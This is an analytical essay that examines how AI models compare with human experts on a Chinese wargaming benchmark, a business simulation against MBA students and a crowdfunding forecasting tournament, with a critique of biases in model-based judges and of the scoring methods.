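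**Length and style.** Soumik gave five judges pairs of answers in which one answer was longer but no better. The bias score was the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. It ranged from +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B to −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4, which slightly preferred the shorter answers. Formatting had a larger effect. Four of the five judges strongly preferred answers with headings and bullet points to plain prose with the same content, while two human markers showed only a slight preference. This could be a serious problem when comparing plans by people and models, because an officer may write a few terse paragraphs while a model produces several pages with headings, and the judge may score the model's plan higher for its presentation.

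**Position.** When a judge compares two plans, their order can affect the verdict. Researchers usually repeat the comparison with the order reversed and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found that judges from four open-weight model families changed their choice in 55.4% of pairs after such a swap. Choosing at random would change the verdict in only half of pairs, so these judges must often have followed the order itself. Soumik found almost no position bias, but used different judges and pairs of identical answers, where a tie is the obvious verdict. Researchers therefore need to check the judge they use. Marking each plan separately against a rubric avoids the problem.

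Judges also tend to favour answers from their own model family. This bias is hard to measure because a Qwen judge may favour Qwen's answers simply because they are better. Awuni and colleagues therefore compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, and found that support was 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points higher when the judge came from that family.

This bias persists even when the criteria are clear. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a program can check, such as whether code passes a test, so they knew when a judge was wrong. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to approve its own failing code as failing code from unrelated models. Overall, 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were correct, so the ratio probably compares small error rates. On medical conversations, where the criteria are more subjective,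 this kind of bias moved scores by up to 10 points. On another test, a panel of judges from five model families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

Human plans might be at a disadvantage with every model judge, because people belong to no model family. Awuni and colleagues found that judges favoured text they could predict more easily, and that this accounted for much of the family effect. Human writing may be harder for a model to predict than another model's writing. However, neither study tested human plans, so this possible disadvantage still needs to be checked.

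To check a judge, researchers have human experts mark a sample of the same answers without knowing who wrote them, and then measure how often the judge agrees. Simple agreement can flatter the judge. If the judge and the expert each pass 80% of items at random, they will agree 68% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this in the same way that a normalised score corrects for random play:

Kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

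With 85% agreement in this example, kappa would be only 0.53. The best setup in Soumik's tests agreed with human preferences 71% of the time, with a kappa of 0.549. Awuni and colleagues kept the labels of two human markers, who agreed with each other on only 66.5% of items, with a kappa of 0.482. A fair test therefore also measures how often the experts agree with one another. Both studies used general questions, so a judge of military or business plans needs its own test, such as the one in *MA-Bench*.

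A judge can agree closely with experts and still bias the comparison between people and models. Suppose it wrongly fails 10% of the items in human plans and wrongly passes 10% of the items in model plans. It agrees with the experts on 90% of items in both groups, but it shifts the gap between people and models by 20 percentage points in the models' favor. Researchers can detect this bias by reporting the number and direction of the judge's errors separately for human and model plans.

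## How far behind elite wargamers were the models of 2025?

In June 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 60.0 out of 100 for its wargame plans, the highest score of any model in the policy test of WGSR-Bench. Elite wargamers scored 92.3, professional-level players 80.7 and ordinary players 45.0. Yin, Xu and colleagues built the benchmark at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and tested about 150 volunteers as well as the models. But a model graded the plans, and people and models took the test differently, which makes the size of the gap less certain.

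### Positions from a real wargame

The benchmark has 1,208 questions based on replays of matches on MiaoSuan, a Chinese wargaming platform. Two sides, red and blue, fight on a map of hexagons with units such as tanks and infantry.

Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Intelligent Decision Making Technology and Challenge of Wargame*, explain why games of this kind are hard. Terrain and distance hide enemy units, and a match involves thousands of decisions. Dice affect every attack, so the same shot may destroy a squad or do nothing. Destroyed units never come back. The sides are also unequal. In some scenarios about capturing an objective, red has weaker forces but better reconnaissance, while blue has more tanks.

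WGSR-Bench pauses these matches and tests players on the position. On the part that tests whether they can read the situation on the map, people scored 79.9 and the best model scored 58.2. The models' results also varied by question type. Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Max, for example, got 69.2% on one type and 12.5% on another.

A second part is about the opponent's preferences and likely next move. The third, on policy, has 364 questions covering 28 kinds of decision. The player gets a picture of the map and a description of the forces, recent moves and constraints. Some questions are multiple choice, and others require a full written plan. The horizon is three to six steps for an immediate tactical problem and 150 to 250 for a campaign, with a maximum of 361.

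Each part tested a different set of models. GPT-4.1 took the policy test but not the opponent test, so there is no way to check whether its plans were weak because it misjudged the enemy.

### The policy scores

On a scale that runs from ordinary players at 0 to elite players at 1, GPT-4.1 stands at 0.32:

(60.0 − 45.0) / (92.3 − 45.0) = 0.32

| Participant | Policy score | Position on the scale |
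|---|---|---|
| Elite players | 92.3 | 1.00 |
| Professional players | 80.7 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.0 | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 | 56.9 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL | 51.1 | 0.13 |
| Ordinary players | 45.0 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 30.0 | −0.32 |

With professionals as the upper end of the scale instead, GPT-4.1 had covered 42% of the distance.

Yin, Xu and colleagues conclude that AI models were clearly better than ordinary players. Three of the four models were, but Gemini 2.5 was as far below ordinary players as GPT-4.1 was above them. The researchers attribute the 30-point gap between those two models to differences in architecture and specialised training. The test can't show this, because neither company has published its model's full design and the same gap could come from how well each model read the map or followed the answer format. "Gemini 2.5" is also the name of a family of models, some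 much weaker than others.

### How the judge arrived at a score

The judge was another Alibaba model, Qwen-2.5-VL-72B. It gave each answer a mark from 1 to 5 on five criteria:

- whether the answer gets the position and the rules right
- whether its reasoning is consistent
- whether it follows sound principles of play
- how well it predicts the consequences
- whether it is clear and complete

An original idea could earn one bonus point. The judge also compared each answer with a reference answer, although it was supposed to accept a different but equally good plan. A weighted sum then turned the marks into a score out of 100, with weights that depended on the task's type and complexity.

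Variable weights make sense, because predicting consequences matters more in a campaign than in a single exchange of fire, but they can change a score a lot. Suppose a plan gets 4 for facts, 4 for reasoning, 4 for principles, 2 for prediction and 5 for clarity. With equal weights, it earns 76% of the maximum. If prediction counts for 40% and the other criteria for 15% each, it earns 67%. If clarity counts for 40% instead, it earns 82%. That 15-point difference is as large as the one between GPT-4.1 and ordinary players. Using the same weights for everyone's answers to a question would keep the comparison consistent, but the ranking could still depend on the weights the researchers chose.

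The meaning of a low score also depends on the conversion. If the program divides the marks by five, an answer with the lowest mark on every criterion gets 20 out of 100, and Gemini 2.5's score of 30.0 means an average mark of 1.5. With marks that low, I would suspect that many of its answers were unreadable or had the map badly wrong. If the program instead rescales the marks so that the lowest possible score is 0, a score of 30.0 means an average mark of 2.2, which looks more like ordinary weak play.

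Qwen 2.5 VL, one of the models tested, came from the same family as the judge. Any favouritism was not enough to put it ahead of GPT-4.1 or Claude 3.7. But Qwen beat ordinary players by only 6.1 points, and favouritism as large as Pombal and colleagues sometimes found in medical conversations could account for that whole lead.

I am more worried about whether the judge could detect factual errors in a plan. To mark factual correctness, it had to identify where the units were and what they could do, and the related Qwen-VL-Max had done very badly on some questions of this kind. A reference answer helps only with the facts it mentions. Yin, Xu and colleagues appear to report no comparison between this judge's marks and those of expert wargamers, which would have been the natural check.

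The judge gave elite players very high marks, so it could reward human answers. If it favored the long, tidy prose that models tend to write, correcting for that would widen the gap between GPT-4.1 and elite players and shrink GPT-4.1's lead over ordinary ones. A player who knew what to do but explained it in one line would also lose marks for completeness. GPT-4.1's lead over ordinary players is therefore the weaker of the two findings.

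### People had practice that the models may not have had

The human volunteers began with a slide presentation of the scenario and its objectives. They then played several interactive rounds, making decisions and seeing the consequences. Finally, they wrote an analysis of the game, explaining their reasoning and identifying the key decisions.

The models, by contrast, seem to have answered each question from the map and the description alone. Yin, Xu and colleagues describe the scenarios as identical for both groups, but a scenario is easier for someone who has already played it. In the supply problem, a commander who has seen a raid close the bridge for a day is unlikely to forget to plan for one.

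It is also unclear which human answers the judge marked. If they included the analyses written after the game, people were explaining consequences they had already seen, while the models had to predict them. In the breakdown by criterion, GPT-4.1's two most notable weaknesses were prediction and factual correctness, the second of which depends partly on reading the map. Both weaknesses could be real, but neither clearly shows that the model is weak at strategy.

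Elite players may also have already known MiaoSuan's units, maps and scoring, so part of their lead could come from practice at this one game.

The human groups are hard to identify precisely. The opponent test has elite, professional and general participants, while the policy test has elite, expert and average (also labeled "regular") ones. These are probably the same three groups, but the criteria for sorting people matter as much as the labels. The results also don't appear to include group sizes or error bars.

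Suppose, as a rough guide, that individual scores within each group have a standard deviation of 15 points. With 50 people in each group, the 11.6-point gap between elite and professional players would be almost four standard errors, far too large to attribute to chance. With five elite players and 20 professionals, it would be only about 1.5 standard errors, and chance could easily explain it. Sampling error would be unlikely to explain GPT-4.1's 32-point gap to the elite in either case.

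### Is coalition play a special weakness?

Yin, Xu and colleagues divide the policy questions into four types: non-cooperative games, where each side pursues its own interests; games of incomplete information, where players lack some information; sequential games, where players move in turn; and coalition games, where several parties must coordinate. They call coalition play the models' greatest weakness and attribute it to a lack of multi-agent reasoning in current architectures. They cite GPT-4.1, which trailed elite players by 33 points on the coalition questions.

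The gaps on the other types are about the same size:

| Points behind elite players | Non-cooperative | Incomplete information | Sequential | Coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 33.3 | 30.7 | 32.7 | 33.0 |
| Claude 3.7 | 30.0 | 33.3 | 33.6 | 43.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL | 32.7 | 38.2 | 43.8 | 42.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 66.9 | 61.8 | 56.4 | 61.1 |

GPT-4.1's largest gap was in non-cooperative games, by a trivial margin. It scored second-best on coalition questions, but elite players also did especially well on them. Against professional players, its coalition gap was the smallest of the four question types, at 17.2 points compared with 19.0 to 21.9 for the others.

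Claude 3.7 fits the researchers' account much better, since it lost at least 10 more points on coalition questions than on any other type. Qwen 2.5 VL was about equally weak at sequential and coalition questions, and Gemini 2.5 did worst at non-cooperative ones. Averaged over the four models, the gap was 45 points on coalition questions and about 41 on each other type. That difference is small for a test with no error bars, and most of it comes from Claude 3.7.

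Some of the researchers' other explanations are also hard to connect with their results. They write that even the best models reached only 45% of expert performance when a plan had to change mid-game, but none of the four types isolates that situation. GPT-4.1's overall score was 74% of the professionals'. They also report a steep decline on plans longer than 150 steps.

### Reading the opponent

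The gap looks quite different in the opponent test. Professional players scored 85.7, elite players 85.5 and ordinary players 77.9. The best model, DeepSeek R1, scored 49.1, followed by Qwen3 with 47.9 and DeepSeek V3 with 45.9. Elite players had no advantage over professionals and led ordinary players by only about eight points, but every model trailed ordinary players by at least 28.8 points.

DeepSeek built R1 on the same base model as V3 and trained it to reason at length before answering. R1 scored only 3.2 points more than V3, so longer reasoning did not seem to help much here.

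The test has two halves. In the first, the player sees a series of moves and infers whether the opponent seeks or avoids risk, and whether the opponent prefers early or late rewards. In the second, the player is told these preferences and chooses the opponent's most likely next action from a list. Because the three human groups did similarly well, ordinary players are a useful comparison:

| Question | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3 | DeepSeek V3 | Ordinary players |
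|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infer: seeks risk | 54.6 | 38.2 | 30.9 | 80.6 |
| Infer: avoids risk | 43.1 | 47.1 | 50.9 | 84.1 |
| Infer: prefers late reward | 84.0 | 68.0 | 80.0 | 72.8 |
| Infer: prefers early reward | 45.2 | 58.1 | 41.9 | 72.0 |
| Predict: seeks risk | 31.1 | 35.2 | 30.7 | 80.0 |
| Predict: avoids risk | 21.9 | 33.2 | 28.3 | 83.5 |
| Predict: prefers late reward | 60.6 | 61.5 | 60.6 | 84.1 |
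| Predict: prefers early reward | 48.3 | 42.7 | 48.3 | 82.7 |

Yin, Xu and colleagues conclude that people beat the models on every dimension. The one exception is recognising an opponent who prefers late rewards, where DeepSeek R1 and V3 both beat ordinary players and R1 scored 84.0, slightly above the professionals' 83.3.

The two models' high scores on patient opponents may reflect a tendency to answer "late reward" whatever they see, rather than an especially good understanding of those opponents. Such a tendency would lower their scores when that answer is wrong, so averaging the two reward scores removes most of its effect. R1 then gets 64.6 and ordinary players 72.4, a gap of about eight points. For attitudes to risk, the same averages are 48.9 and 82.4, so most of R1's deficit in the first half of the test comes from the questions about risk.

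The researchers also interpret the high late-reward scores as a sign that models prefer long horizons when they reason about time. But those questions are about what the opponent wants, not how far ahead a model can plan.

Some of the models may have been guessing, depending on how many options the opponent questions had, which the researchers' description does not give. The first half seems to offer a choice between two opposites. If so, guessing would average 50% across the two risk categories, even with a strong preference for one answer, and R1 (48.9%), Qwen3 (42.7%) and V3 (40.9%) did no better than that. However, the questions also used phrases such as "moderately high risk", which suggests that there may have been more than two levels. With four options, chance would be 25%, and all three models would have beaten it.

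The second half is explicitly multiple choice. The models' six scores for predicting from attitudes to risk ranged from 21.9% to 35.2%:

| Number of options | Chance score | Risk predictions at or below chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 6 of 6 |
| 3 | 33.3% | 5 of 6 |
| 4 | 25% | 1 of 6 |
| 5 | 20% | 0 of 6 |

With four options, a common format, most of these scores would be only slightly above chance. Yin, Xu and colleagues write that the models scored above random overall, but that the models' inferences about risk were often near random.

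A score well below chance would be harder to explain than one at chance, because a player with no understanding should still guess right some of the time. It would suggest that the models were repeating the same mistake. They might, for example, have used a different definition of a risky move from the question writers. The scoring program might also have marked answers as wrong because it couldn't read them. A few sample questions with the models' answers would probably show the cause.

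The best and worst models were on average 16 points apart when inferring preferences but only 6 points apart when predicting actions, and R1 and V3 had identical scores on two of the prediction categories. This is evidence against the researchers' suggestion that the second half, predicting actions, is especially sensitive to small differences between models.

These results are still evidence that the models of early 2025 were bad at something most people found fairly easy. But I wouldn't read the 29-point gap as a measure of how well the models understood opponents in general, because too much of it comes from one concept, risk, that they may have interpreted differently.

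### An agent that plays whole matches

The three tests use positions and written answers, but Yin, Xu and colleagues also built an agent that plays complete matches. It follows the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a description of decision-making from military theory. Its language model came from Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, but fixed rules handled the planning stage between choosing an objective and carrying it out. The researchers call the study preliminary because they had not yet combined the agent with the abilities covered by all three tests.

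The agent played 16 scenarios against scripted opponents, taking each side in turn, and won about 41% of its matches on average. It won 19% of matches against the red script but 63% against the blue script. In six of the scenarios it never beat the red script, though in one of those six it won every match against the blue script.

Unequal sides could explain much of this. If a scenario strongly favours red, even a good player will usually lose as blue. To separate the agent's skill from the effect of the scenario, the researchers would need to know how often the script beats itself from each side. The samples also seem small enough for luck to matter. Every win rate is a multiple of 10%, which suggests ten matches per side in each scenario, and three wins in ten is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 11% to 60%.

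The results include no games in which humans played against the same scripts or against the agent, so a 41% win rate could be better or worse than an ordinary player's.

The harness probably matters a great deal too. *Decision Technology Based on Large Language Model for Wargame* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate agent from some of the same researchers. A language model assigns tasks to teams of units, then breaks them down for individual units. The teams communicate, and the agent keeps a memory and reflects on lost matches. On a fixed map, it won 81.0% of its matches against three programs. It won 78.0% without the memory and 74.4% without communication between teams.

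The more elaborate agent beat DemoAgent, the weakest of the three programs, 90% of the time as red and 98% as blue. It isn't clear that DemoAgent was the same script as the "demo" opponents in WGSR-Bench, and the scenarios were probably different, so the win rates aren't directly comparable. But the result makes it risky to treat 41% as the limit of what language models could do in wargames in 2025.

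AlphaWar, another of the three programs, had already played against people. It faced professional-level opponents in 2020 and passed a Turing test, meaning that its play could be mistaken for a human's, according to the 2023 review by Yin and colleagues. It learned partly by playing against itself and was not a language model. The newer agent beat AlphaWar in 64% of matches as red and 86% as blue.

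The newer agent would not necessarily do well against professionals, because an agent can play like a person without being able to beat one. The same review also warns that strategies in wargames can beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so an agent that exploits AlphaWar's habits might lose to a person who doesn't share them.

A direct test would have people and models play the same scenarios from both sides. *RuleSmith* (2026), a paper on automatically balancing game rules, includes a small test of this kind. People played a strategy game against agents based on InternVL3.5, an open-weight model. They won 55 of 60 games against a version with two billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and 48 of 60 against one with eight billion. The 95% intervals for these win rates were 82% to 96% and 68% to 88%. The human players were the paper's own authors, and both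 models were far smaller than frontier models, so the size of the gap is weak evidence of how far frontier models were behind elite wargamers. However, the test does report win counts and intervals for each side, which the results of the MiaoSuan agent do not.

### What about newer models?

As of December 2026, WGSR-Bench seems to have had no later version, no replication and no published test of newer models. OpenAI's o3, released in the same month as GPT-4.1, was already available when the benchmark came out and was stronger on hard reasoning problems. The 32-point gap therefore describes a few models from the first half of 2025, and there is little sign that the researchers tried to get the best performance out of them.

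Other researchers have since built related tests. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a broad benchmark of military decision-making. In *Beyond Scaling* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), models fought one another under time pressure in a wargame on a hexagonal map. In *GENSTRAT* (2026), 12 models played 50 newly generated card games, and newer and larger models generally did better.

Current models would therefore probably score above 60.0 on the policy questions. *GENSTRAT* had no human players, so it doesn't show how close they would come to 92.3.

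Models may also still struggle to keep track of the position. In *Age of LLM*, Ricci (2026) had 15 reasoning models play 54 matches on a small grid where much of the enemy's activity was hidden. About 58% of their illegal actions came from mistakes about hidden information or the current state of the game. WGSR-Bench had found a similar weakness in reading the map a year earlier, though Ricci's matches were too few and too unevenly distributed to rank the models reliably.

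## How do models compare with trained managers?

Several models from early 2025 scored above the average MBA student in a business simulation used for teaching, while some more powerful models, including GPT-5, scored below it. Allen and McDonald ran the simulation with 34 models and compared the leading ones with the records of 249 students. The more powerful models made good profits but spent very little on the product the company would need later. Whether that was bad strategy depends partly on how heavily profit should count, which nobody told the players.

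### Eight years at a battery company

The simulation, Back Bay Battery, puts the player in charge of a fictional battery manufacturer. At the start, an established type of battery brings in about 80% of revenue, and supercapacitors, a newer way of storing energy, bring in the rest. Customers want batteries for cars, warehouse equipment or backup power, and each group cares about different qualities.

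Every year the player sets 14 numbers, seven for each of the two products: a sales forecast, a price and research budgets for five areas, such as energy capacity and production cost.

The forecasts matter because total research spending can't exceed 3% of forecast revenue. A forecast of $200 million would allow $6 million of research, so an optimistic manager gets more to spend. But the company fires a manager who is too optimistic or loses money for too long. The run ends early if any of these happens:

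- sales fall at least 50% short of the forecast in a single year
- sales fall more than 20% short for more than three years
- the company makes a loss three years in a row

Around the fourth year, foreign competition pushes down prices, and sales of the old batteries drop. Good management can reduce the damage but not prevent it. Supercapacitors need several years of focused research before many customers want them, and then sales can grow very quickly. The investment looks like a waste at first, as repairing the bridge does in the supply problem. Unlike the commander, though, the manager doesn't know whether or when it will pay off.

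A manager who spends only on the old batteries can make a high total profit, but usually ends with a weaker company than they started with. The best results usually come from making the old business more efficient while investing modestly in supercapacitors from early on. Managers who shift too much money to supercapacitors too soon lose the battery profits that fund the research.

In the simulation, the same decisions always produce the same results, so if a model does well in one run and badly in the next, the difference comes from its own decisions.

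### Students and models at the same desk

The students were second-year MBA students at a leading American university who took a course on strategic innovation in one of five years between 2018 and 2025. Each spent one to two hours on the simulation outside class. The students probably expected a new technology to overtake established companies in the simulation because their course covered how this happens, whereas the models got no such hint.

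Nobody supervised the students, and some in the last three groups (2023–2025) may have used AI despite instructions not to. If so, it doesn't seem to have helped much. Based on the yearly figures, average total revenue was about $1.20 billion in those groups and $1.40 billion in the two earlier ones, while average profit hardly changed. Allen and McDonald reached nearly the same conclusions about the models whichever groups they used.

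The students' profits also varied widely. Mean total profit was $62.1 million with a standard error of $5.1 million, which implies a standard deviation of about $80 million. Some students probably lost money overall, and others must have made far more than the average. A model that beats the average student could still earn much less than a good one.

For the models, a program copied each year's sales figures, customer preferences, accounts and market news into a prompt. The model replied with its 14 numbers and an explanation. If the numbers didn't fit the required format or the budget, the model had up to three more tries.

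The researchers also disguised the case, because teaching materials about it are online. They rewrote the opening briefing and renamed Back Bay Battery "EnergyCo", the old product "AeroBond Matrix" and the supercapacitor "Quantum Storage Cell". When they asked six models about the new name, four made up a simulation and two answered that it was unfamiliar.

This check is limited because it tested only the new name. A model playing the game is also told about a mature product that brings in most of the revenue, a risky new product and a limited research budget, and it might recognise a well-known teaching case from those details. A better test would show models the whole disguised briefing and ask what it reminds them of. Contamination is still unlikely to explain the main result, because newer models were probably trained on at least as much text about the case as older ones, and many of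 them did worse.

### Which models beat the students

OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest overall score, followed by o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. All four beat the student average. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored far below that average, as expected for older models. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored below it, and only slightly above GPT-4 Turbo. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers added in December 2025, fell short of the students as well. Most of the 13 open-weight models did considerably worse than the proprietary ones. The paper charts the scores with 95% intervals, but its text gives the sizes of few of these gaps.

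The models' explanations fit their results. In one run, GPT-5 wrote, "Pause all QSC R&D due to long lead times" (QSC was the disguised name for supercapacitors). To protect the core business, Gemini 2.5 Pro also declined to fund the new product. These models also tended to be fired earlier, which reduced their total revenue.

Allen and McDonald describe a decline over time, but release dates explain only part of the pattern. OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini on the same day in April 2025, yet the smaller o4-mini came second, while o3, the more capable model on most other tests, fell below the students. Some feature of the larger models, or of their training, may matter more than their age.

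Larger models did not always do better in a newer simulation either. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, Han, Qian and colleagues (2026) had 11 models run a company's finances for up to 132 months. Each month the model could close the books to get accurate accounts, try to raise money or do nothing. New money took one to six months to arrive, and a company that ran out of cash scored zero. Only 16% of runs lasted the full period, and a model with nine billion parameters did much better than its counterpart with 397 billion.

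Allen and McDonald suspect that training for coding, science and chat has made recent models worse at handling uncertainty, which would fit the theory that language models are mainly backward-looking. Among the older models they tested, those with higher scores on a test of graduate-level science also tended to score higher at running the battery company. Among the newer ones, higher science scores went with lower company scores. However, this pattern comes from a small number of models and is weak evidence about the cause. A model that simply optimised for profit would produce the same pattern.

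### What the composite score rewards

The overall score combines three outcomes: total profit, total revenue and revenue from supercapacitors in the final year. The researchers exclude the final-year supercapacitor revenue from total revenue to avoid counting it twice. They rescale each outcome so that the worst run gets 0 and the best gets 1. The overall score is the unweighted average of the three scaled outcomes, so a run gets 1 only if it is the best on all three.

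Suppose run A puts profit first and has scaled outcomes of 0.9 for profit, 0.3 for revenue and 0.1 for supercapacitors. Run B is more balanced, with 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6. Their order depends on the weight given to profit, with the rest split evenly between the other two outcomes:

| Weight on profit | Run A (profit first) | Run B (balanced) |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| One half | 0.55 | 0.55 |
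| Two thirds | 0.67 | 0.53 |

Weighting the three outcomes equally favors growth, because two of them reward it. Across the model runs, final supercapacitor revenue had a correlation of 0.76 with total revenue but only 0.20 with profit. A manager who expands the new business therefore gains on two measures, compared with mainly one for a manager who protects profit.

Another problem with the scaling is that a single exceptional run can change everyone's score. If someone doubled the previous record for supercapacitor revenue and the worst run had none, A's 0.1 would become 0.05 and B's 0.6 would become 0.3. B's lead would shrink from 0.13 to 0.05, even though neither company's results had changed. Allen and McDonald warn that composites from different sets of runs aren't comparable unless they use the same best and worst values, and recommend reading the composite alongside the three raw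 outcomes.

There is a good argument for rewarding growth, because the company is meant to continue after the simulation's final year, and a business with a shrinking product and no replacement would be worth less to a buyer. But neither the students nor the models knew they would be scored this way. The simulation doesn't tell students which outcome to maximise, and the standard prompt asked models only to make the year's strategic decisions from the information provided. GPT-5 may have been pursuing profit competently. The students had a better chance of guessing what the exercise was about, because they had just taken a course about the danger of neglecting new technologies.

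### Changing the goal and removing the firing rules

To test whether the models had misread the goal, Allen and McDonald reran the proprietary models with an added instruction to maximise revenue from the emerging technology while keeping the existing markets profitable.

GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better with the added instruction, but still trailed the lighter models that had received the standard prompt. A misunderstanding about the goal is therefore unlikely to explain their whole deficit. If they had been able to build the new business and simply had not done so, the instruction should have helped more.

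The same instruction badly hurt models such as o3-mini, which invested heavily in supercapacitors, made losses and lost their jobs much earlier. With this prompt, the average score was lower, and newer models generally scored higher than older ones, the opposite of the recent trend under the standard prompt. Because one added instruction changes the ranking this much, the ranking is an unreliable basis for choosing a model to advise a company.

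The new prompt didn't match the composite either, since it told the models to prioritize one of the three outcomes. A more direct test would tell both people and models that profit, revenue and final supercapacitor revenue count equally. Low scores would then be easier to attribute to poor planning.

The other test used the simulation's basic mode, in which the company can't fire the manager. GPT-5 and o3 again made high profits and earned little from supercapacitors, so early dismissal can't be the main reason they neglected the new product.

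Two models were notable exceptions to the earlier ranking. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, came first, and o3-mini dropped noticeably. Allen and McDonald note that o3-mini had often done well in the main test because its cautious pricing kept it from being fired. In many runs it invested very little in supercapacitors and still finished with about $50 million of revenue from them. o3-mini was thus the best model in the main test partly because it handled forecasts and prices carefully, and it did not invest especially boldly.

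GPT-5.2's result makes a general decline in frontier models less plausible, although it can't be compared with the students' results because they all played with the firing rules. The study's public page, *BBB Benchmark*, describes the same decline among the latest models. There seem to be no published scores for the frontier models of late 2026, so it is unclear whether the weakness has lasted.

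### An earlier game with market shocks

An earlier experiment, described in Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024), produced a mixed result. It had 344 participants and used a management game that simulated the American car industry. One of the researchers had founded the company that designed the game. According to heise online's *AI as boss*, the players were students at Asian universities and managers at a South Asian bank. Each round represented a financial year, and the aim was to raise the company's market value without being dismissed by a virtual board.

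The researchers compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with only four of these people: the two best students and two managers. GPT-4o did better on almost every business measure, including profit and market share, but the board fired it sooner than the students. It had pursued growth and profit so hard that it had little room to adapt to the game's sudden shocks, such as the collapse in demand during the Covid-19 pandemic. The best students grew more cautiously.

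Despite their business experience, the managers made the same mistake and lost their jobs in the game sooner than the students did. It is therefore hard to treat the failure as specific to AI.

"Better on almost every measure" is a generous summary of GPT-4o's results, since staying in the job was half of the aim. But the model was compared with the best students, so its lead on profit and market share is more impressive than a lead over the average player would have been. The game compared only four people with one model, so it can't support conclusions much stronger than these. GPT-4o is also now several generations old.

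GPT-4o and GPT-5 both favoured near-term results, but GPT-4o expanded too aggressively for a market that could collapse, whereas GPT-5, at the battery company, invested too little in a market that was about to grow.

### Predicting which ventures will succeed

Models did much better when they only had to judge other people's plans. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) tested predictions of which of 30 American technology projects would raise the most money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The projects included a robot carpet cleaner and an app for finding basketball games.

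The researchers collected every prediction over three days in the autumn of 2025, while the campaigns were still running. All the projects had started after the models' training data ended, so no model could have memorised the results. Every prediction was based on the same summaries of roughly 500 words, which left out the projects' names and the amounts raised so far.

Each of the 19 models made 870 comparisons, covering every pair of the 30 projects twice, once in each order. For each comparison, the model wrote a short analysis and picked a winner. Each model's ranking ordered the projects by number of wins.

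The 346 managers, recruited through an online research platform, shared the same task. Each made only three comparisons, and the researchers pooled the answers into one ranking. The three investors were current or recent MBA students with backgrounds in fields such as banking and venture capital. Each worked alone on camera with printed summaries and ranked all 30 projects.

Csaszar and colleagues scored each ranking by its rank correlation with the real one. The standard formula, if there are no ties, is:

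Rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared errors in place) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of projects, and a project predicted to finish third that actually finishes seventh has an error of four places. Perfect agreement gives 1 and random ordering gives about 0. Working backward through the formula shows roughly how far off each ranking was, using the square root of the average squared error:

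| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Typical error in places | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 6.2 | 79% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 9.1 | 67% |
| Managers, pooled | 0.19 | 11.0 | 56% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 12.0 | 52% |
| Random order | 0 | 12.2 | 50% |

The GPT-5 models, apart from the very small GPT-5 Nano, scored between 0.67 and 0.71, so Gemini's result wasn't an outlier. In a second set of 26 projects, which people did not judge, the models' correlations were slightly lower, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and the GPT-5 family again did well.

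The lead over the pooled managers is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.001). The lead over the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063, just above the usual 0.05 threshold). The best person got about three pairs in five right, according to both the paper's introduction and a University of Michigan article, *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* (Smelser, 2026). The paper's detailed results give 67%, which makes the gap somewhat smaller.

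Some features of the design may have helped the models. The investors had to sort 30 projects at once, while the models made hundreds of simple choices between pairs of projects, a method that Csaszar and colleagues recommend because it gives steadier rankings. GPT-5 also wrote the summaries, and a model's prose may be easier for other models to use than for people. The managers used the paired method too, but their 0.19 is for a ranking built from the choices of hundreds of people, so it doesn't show how well a good manager would have done alone.

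The human forecasters look better if the goal is to find the biggest winners. The researchers added up the money raised by each forecaster's top five picks and divided it by the money raised by the actual top five. Random picks would score 19%. The best investor scored 50%, but the managers' pooled forecasts scored 85%, about the same as the leading models.

Two projects account for much of this difference. A ring for controlling a computer and a modular vacuum cleaner together raised about $911,000, which was 78% of the money raised by the real top five. Anyone who picked both scored at least 78%, and anyone who missed either one could score at most 66%. The managers' 85% is therefore weak evidence that they were skilled, and the best investor's 50% is weak evidence that he or she was not.

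Combining the ranking from Gemini, the best model, with the best investor's ranking lowered the correlation from 0.74 to 0.67. The researchers combined the rankings only mechanically and didn't test having people and models discuss the projects together.

Csaszar told Smelser that the result was not yet a "chess moment" for strategy. Chess had a world champion to beat, but nobody knows who the best strategic forecaster is, and three investors with an MBA background are not an adequate substitute.

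### Judging a plan and carrying one out

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 beat every human forecaster in the tournament but did worse than the average student at the battery company. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4 was among the best at the battery company, while the two Claude models in the tournament, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, ranked near the bottom of the models. Csaszar and colleagues cite Allen and McDonald's study as evidence that models outperform people in simulations, but only some of the models in that study did.

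A forecast doesn't change how much money a project raises, and a mistake about one pair doesn't make the next pair harder to judge. In managing a company, earlier decisions affect later ones. If the company skips supercapacitor research in the second year, the manager can't recover the lost time in the sixth. The manager must also come up with options, divide a budget and change course when the figures are disappointing.

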